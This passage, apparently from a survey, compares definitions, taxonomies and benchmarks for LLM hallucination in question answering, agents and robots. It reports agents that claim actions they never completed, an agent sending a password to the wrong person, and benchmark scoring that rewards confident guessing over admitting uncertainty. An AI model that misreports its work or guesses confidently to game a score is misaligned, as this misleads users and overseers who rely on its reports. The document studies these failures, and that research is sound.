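If a question's self-consistency is at least 0.8, they class the result as either a consistent fact or a persistent error. They class anything lower as "randomness", even if the model answered correctly under the benchmark's usual prompt.

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On Med-HALT, a medical set, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35%, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy when the answer options were shuffled was less than half a percentage point. But Llama 2 changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions, and Llama 3 on only 31.0%. Ganesh and colleagues argue that these models do different kinds of harm, because changing answers confuse people and erode trust,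 while a persistent error gives everyone the same misinformation.

The two schemes can give the same replies different labels. Suppose an evaluator asks a multiple-choice question in 11 ways, and the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, including to the original prompt, and the right answer once. Kim and colleagues would call this a semantic illusion, because one prompt worked. Ganesh and colleagues would call it a persistent error, because the self-consistency is 10/11 × 9/10, or about 0.82. The first label suggests trying a better prompt, and the second suggests checking facts against an outside source or cleaning up the training data. The second approach is probably better here, because the right answer appeared so rarely.

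Researchers also use the term "confabulation" inconsistently. Ganesh and colleagues note that some earlier authors use it for random errors, which is nearly the opposite of what Kim and colleagues mean by it.

Ganesh and colleagues also report that hallucination detectors "detect consistency, not correctness", but their results show only that the detectors track consistency more closely than correctness. They tested four simple detectors on three benchmarks. Average scores differed significantly (p < 0.05) between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6. The general point is sound, since a detector that relies on signs of uncertainty is likely to miss an error that the model always repeats.

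Retrieving documents reduced errors overall but turned some persistent errors into random ones. The search step returned different documents for different paraphrases.

### Hedging instead of declining

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, also define hallucination as confident error. They ask what a model should do when unsure. Declining to answer prevents errors but also withholds answers that would have been right, and they argue that this loss is larger than people assume.

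Yona and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between calibration and *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They find that published results for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

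In one simulation, a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28%, and it would need an AUROC of about 0.95 to withhold less than 5%. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the size of the problem but don't measure it in a real model.

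Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge instead of declining to answer. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. If it is well calibrated, declining all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. Giving all 100 with a suitable warning keeps the right answers and makes the errors less harmful. They call the goal *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that the doubt a model expresses should match its internal confidence. That confidence shows in how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This is a third meaning of "faithful", besides agreement with the input and accurate reporting of the model's reasoning.

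The match has to hold answer by answer, because if a model hedges everything, users can't tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. Kim and colleagues' rule doesn't require this. Under their rule, a model that began every reply with "I'm not sure, but" could never produce a confabulation, because confabulation requires that no reply expresses doubt.

One objection is that people prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues respond that a hedge can be brief and local, such as a flag on one date in a long reply. Another objection is that models may contain better signals of truth than anyone has yet extracted, so discrimination could improve a lot. Yona and colleagues think this is worth pursuing but doubt it will work for rare facts. Hedging also can't help with errors the model makes consistently. A model that gives 1931 every time would be faithful in stating it firmly, and MASK would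 count it as honest but inaccurate. Yona and colleagues accept this and say that only better knowledge will fix such errors.

### Why guessing pays

Developers have little reason to train models to hedge or decline if benchmarks penalise it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks do. The usual scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a wild guess scores better on average than declining. They imagine Model A, which signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a similar Model B, which always guesses when unsure and therefore gets the higher score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, give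 no credit for abstention.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models have much to guess about because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, even when the data contain no errors.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They think that adding a few more hallucination tests won't be enough while most tests still reward guessing. The obvious change is to subtract points for wrong answers. To make it worth answering only when confidence is above some threshold *t*, a benchmark can charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The average score from answering is then:

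*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p* is above *t*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is below *t*. Declining scores 0, so answering is the better choice only when *p* is above *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that retrieve documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80%.

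The formula assumes that the model has usable estimates of its own confidence and has been given the penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* keeps the penalty secret to measure how products behave by default. This helps buyers, but a low score could then mean either that a system estimates its confidence badly or that its developer chose a lower threshold.

### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA. This benchmark counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

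| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Points per 100 questions, error costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, error costs 4 | −82 | −276 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it scores lower if each error is penalized by more than about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a model that declined every question would score higher.

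The table also gives three possible "hallucination rates" for each model, depending on what the evaluator divides by. For the newer model, they are 26%, 33% and 54%. HalluLens would report the 54%, along with the refusals.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave responses that matched the description of the subject 38.80% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

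### Results with a penalty for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no documents or search tools and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right.

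Only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. The table shows four of those models, and newer ones have since scored higher. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
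| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but when they didn't have the right answer, GPT-5 gave a wrong one much more often. GPT-5 scored below even Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered fewer than half as many questions correctly.

That last ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were half a point instead of one, GPT-5 would lead Haiku by about 14 to 5. No single index can suit everyone, because the right penalty depends on the use: a wrong answer does little harm in brainstorming and a great deal in prescribing medicine. Publishing the rates of right, wrong and declined answers lets readers apply their own penalty.

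Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to abstain, tries to avoid the problem with a score that gives more weight to right answers as a model declines more questions.

### Errors about a source text

The three proposals that define or sort hallucination by confidence and consistency do little to address faithfulness to a source. Kim and colleagues tested only questions that came without documents, Ganesh and colleagues set faithfulness aside, and Yona and colleagues exclude output that contradicts a source text. This limitation matters because about a fifth of the papers in the audit define hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source.

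If an evaluator extended the label rule by counting an answer as right when it agrees with the source, the labels would suggest the wrong repair. If the shop's chatbot gave 60 days for returns however the customer asked, although the policy in its prompt allowed 30, the evaluator would label this a confabulation. That label is supposed to mean that the model can't reach the information it needs, but the information was in the prompt.

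Summaries are harder still, because ten equivalent requests may produce ten summaries that make different claims. The evaluator would have to match claims across all ten before labelling any of them, and a claim that appears only once would have no match.

To apply the rule, an evaluator also needs a correct answer to compare with, and the rule doesn't specify where to get it. When a source is wrong, like the note that dates the bridge to 1931, the evaluator still has to choose between factuality and faithfulness before asking whether the model was confident or whether another prompt would have produced the correct answer.

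## The view from decision-making

The taxonomies described so far classify text, but language models now also choose actions, such as a route for a car, a movement for a robot arm or a button to click on a web page. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*, argue that this use needs a wider definition of hallucination. (Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks.) They object that Huang and colleagues assess trustworthiness through factuality and faithfulness and, like other surveys, ignore broader uses in decision-making.

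This criticism is about scope, since Huang and colleagues set out to survey language models, not robots. It would be more serious if their two axes couldn't describe robots' errors.

### Four conditions

Chakraborty and colleagues define a hallucination as a model output that breaks a constraint, departs from desired behaviour or is irrelevant to the task, but still looks plausible. In symbols, where C, D, R and P stand for the four properties in the table:

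hallucination = (not C or not D or not R) and P

The developer decides what each property means for a particular use. The last two columns give examples from the survey.

| Property | Requirement | Question answering | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance (C) | Meets hard constraints | Agrees with a database of facts | Each sub-task is feasible |
| Desirability (D) | Tries to meet soft constraints, scored by a cost or reward | Has an informative tone | Earns the highest expected reward |
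| Relevance (R) | Stays within a set of topics | Doesn't refer to unrelated topics | Has no extra steps that stray from the goal |
| Plausibility (P) | Resembles normal output in form | Is well formed and believable | Looks like a reasonable attempt at the goal |

Compliance is the clearest of the four because an output either breaks a hard constraint or doesn't. Compliance can also cover self-contradiction if the developer requires answers to the same prompt to agree.

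Desirability is a matter of degree. One goal the survey suggests for a robot is to finish its task in as few actions as possible. Taken literally, the definition would count a seven-step plan for a six-step job as a hallucination. A developer would have to decide how far a plan may fall short, because the definition sets no threshold.

The survey's wording on relevance is inconsistent. Its definition requires an output to be "completely irrelevant", but its example is a pasta recipe that also suggests a song to play while cooking, and most of that output is relevant.

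The definition requires plausibility, but the survey's guidelines make it optional. Developers should include it if the people affected by the system care about being deceived by output that looks right.

To apply the definition, developers first list the ways the model could fail. They can find these from the hard limits of the setting (such as spaces a robot must not enter), from the preferences of the people affected, and by trying varied inputs to see what goes wrong. They then sort the failures into compliance, desirability and relevance, and choose a measure for each.

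A shop could do this for a customer-service chatbot by making its returns policy a hard constraint and politeness a desired behaviour. A reply that offered 60 days for returns instead of 30 would then count as a hallucination, and so would a rude reply that gave the right number.

### The driving example

The survey's main example is a car guided by a model that processes both images and text. The model searches a map for petrol stations and picks one that has closed. It plans a route that goes against the traffic. It also detects nonexistent pedestrians in front of the car, which makes the car react wrongly.

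The two axes, factuality and faithfulness, already cover the petrol station and the pedestrians. Listing the station as a place to get petrol is a factual error, but it is faithful to the source if an outdated map still shows the station as open. A summariser does the same when it repeats a note that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. The pedestrians are not in the camera image, so reporting them is both false and unfaithful to the input.

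The route is harder to classify because a route isn't a statement. If the model misread the map, an evaluator could say that the route implies a false statement, such as "cars may drive this way down the street". But the model might instead write, "This street is one-way in the other direction, but using it saves two minutes." Both parts of that sentence may be true, and a passenger who asked for the fastest route has got it. The plan is still dangerous, and neither axis covers this fault.

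In the survey's second example, a robot making a sandwich misidentifies an object, produces a plan that it can't carry out, and then collides with a person because it perceived no danger. The misidentification is unfaithful to the image. The infeasible plan implies a false claim about what the robot can do, so factuality can cover it if the evaluator checks the plan against the robot's abilities. The collision is harder to classify because a model that outputs only movement commands makes no statement, such as "the area is clear", that an evaluator could mark as false.

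Some systems check feasibility separately from language. SayCan, one that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, multiplies the probability a language model gives an action by the probability that the robot can carry it out. Suppose the model gives "lift the table" a probability of 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3, and the robot's chances of success are 0.01 and 0.9. The products are 0.006 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the sponge.

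The two axes cover an unsafe plan only if it breaks a safety rule in the prompt or involves a false claim. If the prompt includes "never drive against the traffic", for example, the shortcut is an instruction error and so falls under faithfulness. The wider definition also covers safety requirements that are missing from the prompt, because developers may set constraints that are not given to the model.

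### Extending faithfulness to actions

An agent is a system that uses a language model to choose an action, observes the result and then chooses the next action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends faithfulness to agents by dividing the input into three parts: the task instructions, the history of what the agent has done, and what the agent currently observes. An action can be unfaithful to any of the three. (This Zhang is not the one who divided hallucinations into input-, context- and fact-conflicting.)

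In one case, an agent has to send private messages about passwords to two colleagues, first Mike and then Mark. Its attempt to switch to Mark's chat fails, and the screen still shows Mike's. The agent carries on as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. The action contradicts what is on the screen, so it is unfaithful to the observation.

Zhang and colleagues don't count every wrong action as a hallucination. A robot that tries to walk before standing up may have planned badly without inventing or misperceiving anything, and they class such an action as wrong but not hallucinated.

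*HalluClear* (2026) covers agents that operate graphical interfaces. It separates errors in reading the screen from errors of instruction, logic and fact, but calls all of them hallucinations.

### Five types of agent hallucination

Another approach sorts errors by where in the agent they arise. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines agent hallucinations as fictitious or erroneous operations driven by overconfidence, and divides them into five types: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication. The table shows how far the two axes can describe each type.

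| Type | What goes wrong | Covered by the two axes | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent misunderstands the goal or makes a flawed plan | A misread goal is unfaithful to the instruction | A plan that omits a necessary step but says nothing false |
| Execution | The agent claims to have done something it hasn't, or misuses a tool | The claim is false and contradicts the record of its actions | Choosing an irrelevant tool without making any claim |
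| Perception | The agent's picture of its surroundings is wrong | Misreading a good image is unfaithful; accurately reporting a faulty sensor's reading is faithful but false | Failing to register a hazard |
| Memorisation | The agent retrieves or updates its memory wrongly | Statements based on outdated memories may be false | Deleting information it will need later |
| Communication | Agents exchange bad information | A message can be false or unfaithful to its source | A true message that arrives late or goes to the wrong agent |

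The types do not map neatly onto the axes because the types classify errors by where they began, while the axes classify them by what the output conflicts with. An evaluator could use both labels, recording the invented pedestrians as a perception error that is unfaithful to the camera image. This would give a developer more information than either label alone. Lin and colleagues combine the two schemes at one point, listing factuality and faithfulness hallucinations among the causes of bad communication between agents.

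Some of the boundaries are doubtful. The definition of execution hallucination requires the agent to claim it completed something it didn't, but one sub-type is choosing an irrelevant tool, which an agent could do while reporting its actions honestly. The survey also describes agent hallucinations, in contrast to other errors, as often arising within the agent's own "cognitive processes". But it lists a distorted camera lens as a cause of perception hallucination, which seems more like an equipment fault.

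### How errors spread

Lin and colleagues claim that agent hallucinations have "longer propagation chains" than errors in a single reply. Their description of an agent shows how this could happen. The agent never sees the true state of the world, *s*, directly. It keeps a belief about it, *b*, and works towards a goal, *g*. At each step *t*:

1. It makes a plan from its belief and goal: *p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*).
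2. It turns the plan into an action: *a*ₜ = E(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ).
3. The world changes, and the agent forms an observation: *o*ₜ₊₁ = Z(*s*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ).
4. It stores the action and observation in memory and updates its belief to *b*ₜ₊₁, which it uses for the next plan.

A wrong observation can therefore lead to a wrong belief, then a wrong plan and a wrong action. The belief also appears in the third step, so an agent that wrongly thinks it has opened Mark's chat may misread the next screen. The visible mistake is then a message to the wrong person, although the first error was a failed click.

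Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step had an independent 1% chance of an error, a 100-step task would have a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors aren't independent. One mistake may cause others, but the agent may also notice a bad result and recover, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The survey provides little evidence on which effect is stronger. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that most studies examine a single pass through the loop, and that it is still difficult to find where an error began. They suggest adding a light check at each stage. *AgentHallu* (2026), a later benchmark, tests whether a hallucination can be traced to the step where it arose. It has its own categories for errors, such as those in planning, retrieval and tool use.

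### Is every failure a hallucination?

The main objection to Chakraborty and colleagues' definition is that it makes "hallucination" mean little more than failure. Some of their examples support this, such as stereotyped, violent and racy pictures from image generators, and generated code that could help someone write malware. A violent picture may be undesirable, but it can also be exactly what the user asked for.

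*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* proposes a narrower use of the term, limiting it to false beliefs about the relevant world that show in the model's output. For example, a user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent hallucinates if it tries to click a "Submit" button, because this shows a false belief about the page. If it saw the buttons correctly, choosing a poor action would be a planning error and ignoring the goal would be an instruction-following error. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, similarly labels hallucinations separately from faulty logic and unchecked guesses.

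The narrower use helps a developer decide what to fix. Better perception helps a car that fails to detect a one-way sign, but not one that detects the sign and doesn't follow it.

It can be hard to apply, though, because the evaluator has to infer a belief from an action. Clicking a non-existent button reveals a false belief, but a route down a one-way street, given without explanation, could come from either a false belief or a bad decision. Supporters of a narrower use also disagree about whether actions that violate the task instructions are hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues count them, while *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* does not.

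The best reply for Chakraborty and colleagues comes from their guidelines, where the definition is a template that the developer fills in before testing. A maker of delivery robots could list collisions and impossible movements but leave out tone of voice, which would give "hallucination" a narrow, testable meaning for that robot. The definition also excludes some failures, such as a burst tyre, which isn't a model output, and gibberish, which isn't plausible.

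This reply is only partly convincing. Some driving models choose from a fixed set of actions, such as "idle", "turn right" and "accelerate". Every action in the set is well formed, so a test of form can't exclude any of them, however bad the choice. And if each developer fills in the template differently, one company may count collisions in its hallucination rate while another counts rude replies. The four properties are a useful checklist for planning tests, but the list would be just as useful if a developer called it "unacceptable outputs".

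### A sound model in an unsound system

Even the widest of these definitions covers only errors by the model or agent, but a robot can do harm without any such error. Suppose a robot is moving at one metre per second towards a person one metre away. Its model correctly detects her and outputs a command to stop immediately, but the network delays the command for more than a second, and the robot hits her. The model's output was true, faithful to the camera image, and what the developer wanted.

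*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers at the company Xspark AI and several Chinese universities, treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system. "Embodied" here means that the system acts through physical hardware. The goal is "sustained safe success", which means completing tasks reliably while keeping risk within acceptable limits. The survey's framework has four layers:

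- The model layer proposes actions.
- The system layer carries them out through sensors, computers, motors and brakes, and limits the damage when something fails.
- The evidence layer establishes what the robot can safely do, and under which conditions.
- The deployment layer checks that those conditions still hold when the robot is in use.

The survey gives three reasons why good components may not make a safe system. An instruction can leave out important physical details, as when someone asks for a cup of tea without mentioning that it is full and very hot. The same command can have different effects in different situations. Stopping at once may be safe for a stationary robot arm but dangerous for a robot carrying a person. Finally, components can rely on incompatible assumptions. A planner might use the braking distance that engineers measured with an empty tray, although the robot needs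 more room to stop when the tray is full.

Faithfulness can even make matters worse, because, as the survey points out, a stable controller may faithfully carry out an unsafe objective. A model error, on the other hand, may do no harm if a separate force limit stops the arm in time.

The framework therefore scores task completion and safety together:

safe-success rate = tasks completed without an unacceptable violation ÷ all trials

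Suppose robot A completes 90 of 100 tasks but commits a serious safety violation in 15 of those 90, while robot B completes 80 with no violations. A has the higher completion rate, but its safe-success rate is 75%, against 80% for B. A car that reaches the petrol station by driving against the traffic is an "unsafe success", even if it hits nobody, while one that stops safely and asks for help is a "safe failure". The survey also recommends reporting how severe the violations were, because the rate alone doesn't distinguish a minor breach from a fatal collision if both count as unacceptable.

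The survey proposes six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5, that apply to a particular robot doing particular tasks in a particular setting. T0 means that nobody has substantiated any claim of trustworthiness. At T3, the robot can handle a complete task under tested conditions, and at T5 the developer can keep the claim justified as the robot and its surroundings change. The survey leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field.

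A robot's level depends on its capability, safety, engineering, supporting evidence and management in use, and can't exceed the weakest of these that is critical to safety. If the weak point is the brakes, for example, a better model won't raise the level. A robot with a highly general model may therefore remain at T1 or T2, while a simple industrial machine in a tightly controlled setting could reach T4.

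## Do the scores measure what the taxonomies name?

A taxonomy defines a kind of error in words, and a benchmark turns that definition into a score. Its designers must decide how to split up an answer, what to check the pieces against and who checks them. Each choice can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### One answer, two scores

Suppose a source note describes the Sydney Harbour Bridge as a steel arch in Sydney and wrongly says it opened in 1931. A model's answer makes five claims, one of which repeats the wrong year.

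| Claim | Does the note support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | yes | no |
| It is in Sydney | yes | yes |
| It is a steel arch | yes | yes |
| It carries trains | no | yes |
| It crosses the harbour | no | yes |

The faithfulness score is the share of claims that the source entails, here 3/5. The factuality score is the share that are true, here 4/5. Only 2/5 of the claims are both entailed by the source and true.

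The other two scores don't determine the 2/5. If *F* is the faithfulness score and *T* the factuality score, the share of claims that pass both can be anything from *F* + *T* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *F* and *T*. Here the range is 2/5 to 3/5. A benchmark that publishes only an average for each axis therefore doesn't show how many claims are both true and supported.

The scores also depend on how the evaluator splits, judges and combines claims. Splitting "a steel arch" into "made of steel" and "an arch" gives six claims, and the scores rise to 4/6 and 5/6. Without that split, a generous checker might decide that the name "Sydney Harbour Bridge" implies that the bridge crosses the harbour, which would make faithfulness 4/5. Some benchmarks fail the whole answer for a single bad claim, and under that rule this answer scores zero for both faithfulness and factuality.

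### Short answers

The simplest tests of factuality use questions with one short answer, such as the 4,326 in SimpleQA, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced. If *c* is the share of correct replies and *i* the share of incorrect ones, with the rest not attempted, three scores follow:

- accuracy = *c*
- accuracy when attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*)
- F1, the harmonic mean of those two = 2*c* / (1 + *c* + *i*)

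The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In FACTS Parametric, the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that tests models without documents or search, o3 scores higher than GPT-5 on accuracy (57.0% against 55.7%) but lower on F1 (57.6 against 59.7), because GPT-5 declined to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong.

Short answers are easy to mark, but the SimpleQA paper leaves open whether a model that does well on them also does well on long ones. The marks also depend on the reference answers being correct. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of the original answers were wrong, and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. For FACTS Parametric, three people checked each of the 2,104 questions and confirmed that Wikipedia supports the answer. Even so, one of the benchmark's published examples asks for the record of the boxer Cristian Mijares (59 wins, 9 losses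 and 2 draws). The benchmark's rules require facts that are fixed or tied to a date, but his record would change if he fought again.

### What went wrong with TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions that TrustLLM and *HalluScan* both use, has 817 questions. Bang and colleagues audited it and found problems with the questions, the reference answers and the scoring.

The original test could use a version of GPT-3 as a judge, but OpenAI has withdrawn the underlying model. Most researchers use a multiple-choice score called MC1 instead. The model doesn't write anything. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each answer option *a*, token by token, and takes the option with the highest total as the model's choice:

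score(*a*) = Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | question, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

This formula penalizes longer options, because each extra token normally adds a negative number. An option of five tokens, each with probability 0.5, scores −3.5. An option of ten tokens, each with probability 0.6, scores −5.1 and loses, although each of its tokens is more likely. Bang and colleagues point to a similar problem with tone, where a false option can win because it is phrased the way the model usually writes.

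Llama 3.1 405B took MC1, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test with one correct answer per question, and then answered the same questions in its own words. For more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, MC1 had marked the model wrong when it might have been factually right. One question asks what visionaries in California took to get all their ideas. Llama began by saying, correctly, that the user was probably referring to a stereotype about LSD, but the reference answer is that the visionaries got their ideas from different sources.

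Some of the reference answers are doubtful. According to one, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, but published studies dispute this. According to another, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. The question doesn't mention recreational use, and after the benchmark came out, Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time.

Other reference answers are too strict. The accepted answer to the question of who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" is that nobody knows. Llama replied that people often attribute the line to Freud, without solid evidence that he said it. This answer is better, but it was marked wrong. For some questions, "I have no comment" counts as correct.

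Bang and colleagues also describe the test as saturated, because its questions now appear in training data. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. This exposure raises scores while the faulty marking lowers them, and nobody can tell the size of either effect from the total.

The figure of 200 needs some caution because most of the auditors worked for Llama's developer, and the audit compared answers that Llama wrote freely with options that MC1 selected. A model can write a good answer and still give a false option a higher probability than the true one. The faults in the individual questions don't depend on this comparison, though, and anyone can check them.

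### Long answers

For long answers, evaluators score each claim separately. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures only precision (supported claims ÷ all claims), so the bridge answer would get 4/5 if the checker's reference work had the right opening year. SAFE, a 2024 method that searches the web for evidence, also rewards the amount of correct information. It uses F1@*K*, which combines precision with recall, defined as the number of supported claims divided by *K* and capped at 1. LongWiki's F1@32 is the same measure with *K* set to 32.

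The evaluator chooses *K*, and the choice can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, all true, and answer B makes 40, of which 28 are true.

| | Precision | F1@10 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Answer B | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

A is better if ten facts are enough, and B is better if the reader wants 32 facts and can tolerate 12 errors. Neither value of *K* is wrong, but F1@*K* measures a mixture of accuracy and length, while the taxonomies define factuality as accuracy alone. The bridge answer, for example, has a precision of 0.80 but an F1@32 of 0.22.

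Splitting an answer into claims can also lose information. Bang and colleagues illustrate the step with a sentence saying that the Japanese Empress's flag has a similar chrysanthemum design that is "smaller", on a white background, in a square shape. Their three extracted claims cover the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape, but not the size, so the checker would miss an error in the size.

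### Four ways to score faithfulness

Evaluators score faithfulness by word overlap, entailment, question answering or an LLM judge.

Overlap measures such as ROUGE take little compute, but they give every word roughly the same weight. If a model copies the note about the bridge and changes only the year, to 1923, it keeps 13 of the 14 words and scores very high. "People could first cross this metal span in 1931" is faithful to the note but shares only two words with it, so it scores low. Embedding measures such as BERTScore compare meanings as lists of numbers, which helps with synonyms. But they tend to rate two sentences on the same subject as similar even when the facts differ.

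The company Vectara runs a public leaderboard for summaries, using an entailment classifier called HHEM to score each summary from 0 to 1. Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Summaries scoring 0.49 and 0.02 therefore count the same, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much of either was wrong.

Question-answering measures generate questions from the output, answer them using both the output and the source, and score the share of questions on which the answers agree. For the bridge answer, one question might be "When did the bridge open?", which gets "1931" from both texts. Another might be "What does the bridge carry?", which gets "trains" from the answer and nothing from the note. The measure misses the unsupported claim if no question covers trains, and it reports an error that isn't there if the program takes the wrong answer from the note.

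FACTS Grounding, the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that uses long documents, has two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A response passes only if every claim that needs support has it, so longer responses are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with 20 claims passes 67% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 45% of the time. Two models with the same rate of supported claims can therefore score more than 20 points apart because one writes longer responses.

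The judges also fail responses that don't properly answer the request. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell, and the response says that the company "faced challenges in Q3". This is faithful to the financial report but useless. Failing it is sensible, because otherwise models that give vague answers would win, but the published score then measures faithfulness and helpfulness together.

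### Agreement with human judgement

Researchers usually validate an automatic measure by checking how well it agrees with human judgments. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) collects studies that did this and records which kind of measure agreed best with human judgments. The table counts the comparisons in the review.

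| Task | Comparisons | Language model best | Another kind best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 12 | 5 | 7 (4 question answering, 2 graph, 1 embedding) |
| Question answering | 4 | 4 (one tied with simple matching) | 0 |
| Translation | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Overlap measures were never the best in summarisation or translation. In question answering, the tie was with a check for whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply. This check works well when the answer is a name or a date.

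Malin and colleagues conclude that language models are usually the best evaluators, but this is of limited help because their category includes any measure built on a transformer, apart from embeddings. It groups the modest classifier that Maynez and colleagues trained in 2020 with judges such as GPT-4. The best measure may also still be weak, since it is only being compared with other measures.

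The summarisation results are especially unsettled. Four different kinds of measure won the five comparisons that used XSum, the collection of BBC articles. Most of the 12 comparisons come from papers that introduced the winning measure. Researchers tend to publish a new measure when it beats the old ones on their data, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

Malin and colleagues define "faithfulness" as agreement with "the ground truth or source material", which covers both factuality and faithfulness to a source. The measures for summarisation compare the output with a source, while those for question answering compare it with a reference answer that is supposed to be true, and so test factuality. The evidence that LLM judges work well on short questions therefore doesn't show that they can find unsupported claims in a summary.

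LLM judges can also confuse faithfulness with factuality. Malin and colleagues cite a finding that judges sometimes ignore the reference answer and rely on what they learned in training. A judge that does this while scoring faithfulness is partly measuring factuality. Other studies in the review found that judges' scores changed with the wording of the prompt, or agreed very little with people's scores on a 1-to-5 scale.

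*The FACTS Leaderboard* tested several candidate judges on 320 responses that people had already labelled, 252 as grounded in the document and 68 as ungrounded. The published precision and recall are enough to work out the number of errors.

| Judge | Benchmark version | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | Grounded responses rejected, of 252 | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 | 96% |
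| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 | 64% |
| People | – | 68 | 0 | 79% |

The newer judges catch far more of the ungrounded responses, but people accept more than half of the responses these judges reject. Gemini 2.5 Flash passes nearly the same share of responses as people do, but only because it wrongly passes about as many as it wrongly rejects. A judge that passed every response would catch no ungrounded ones, yet it would agree with people 79% of the time, more often than either of the newer judges (76% and 72%).

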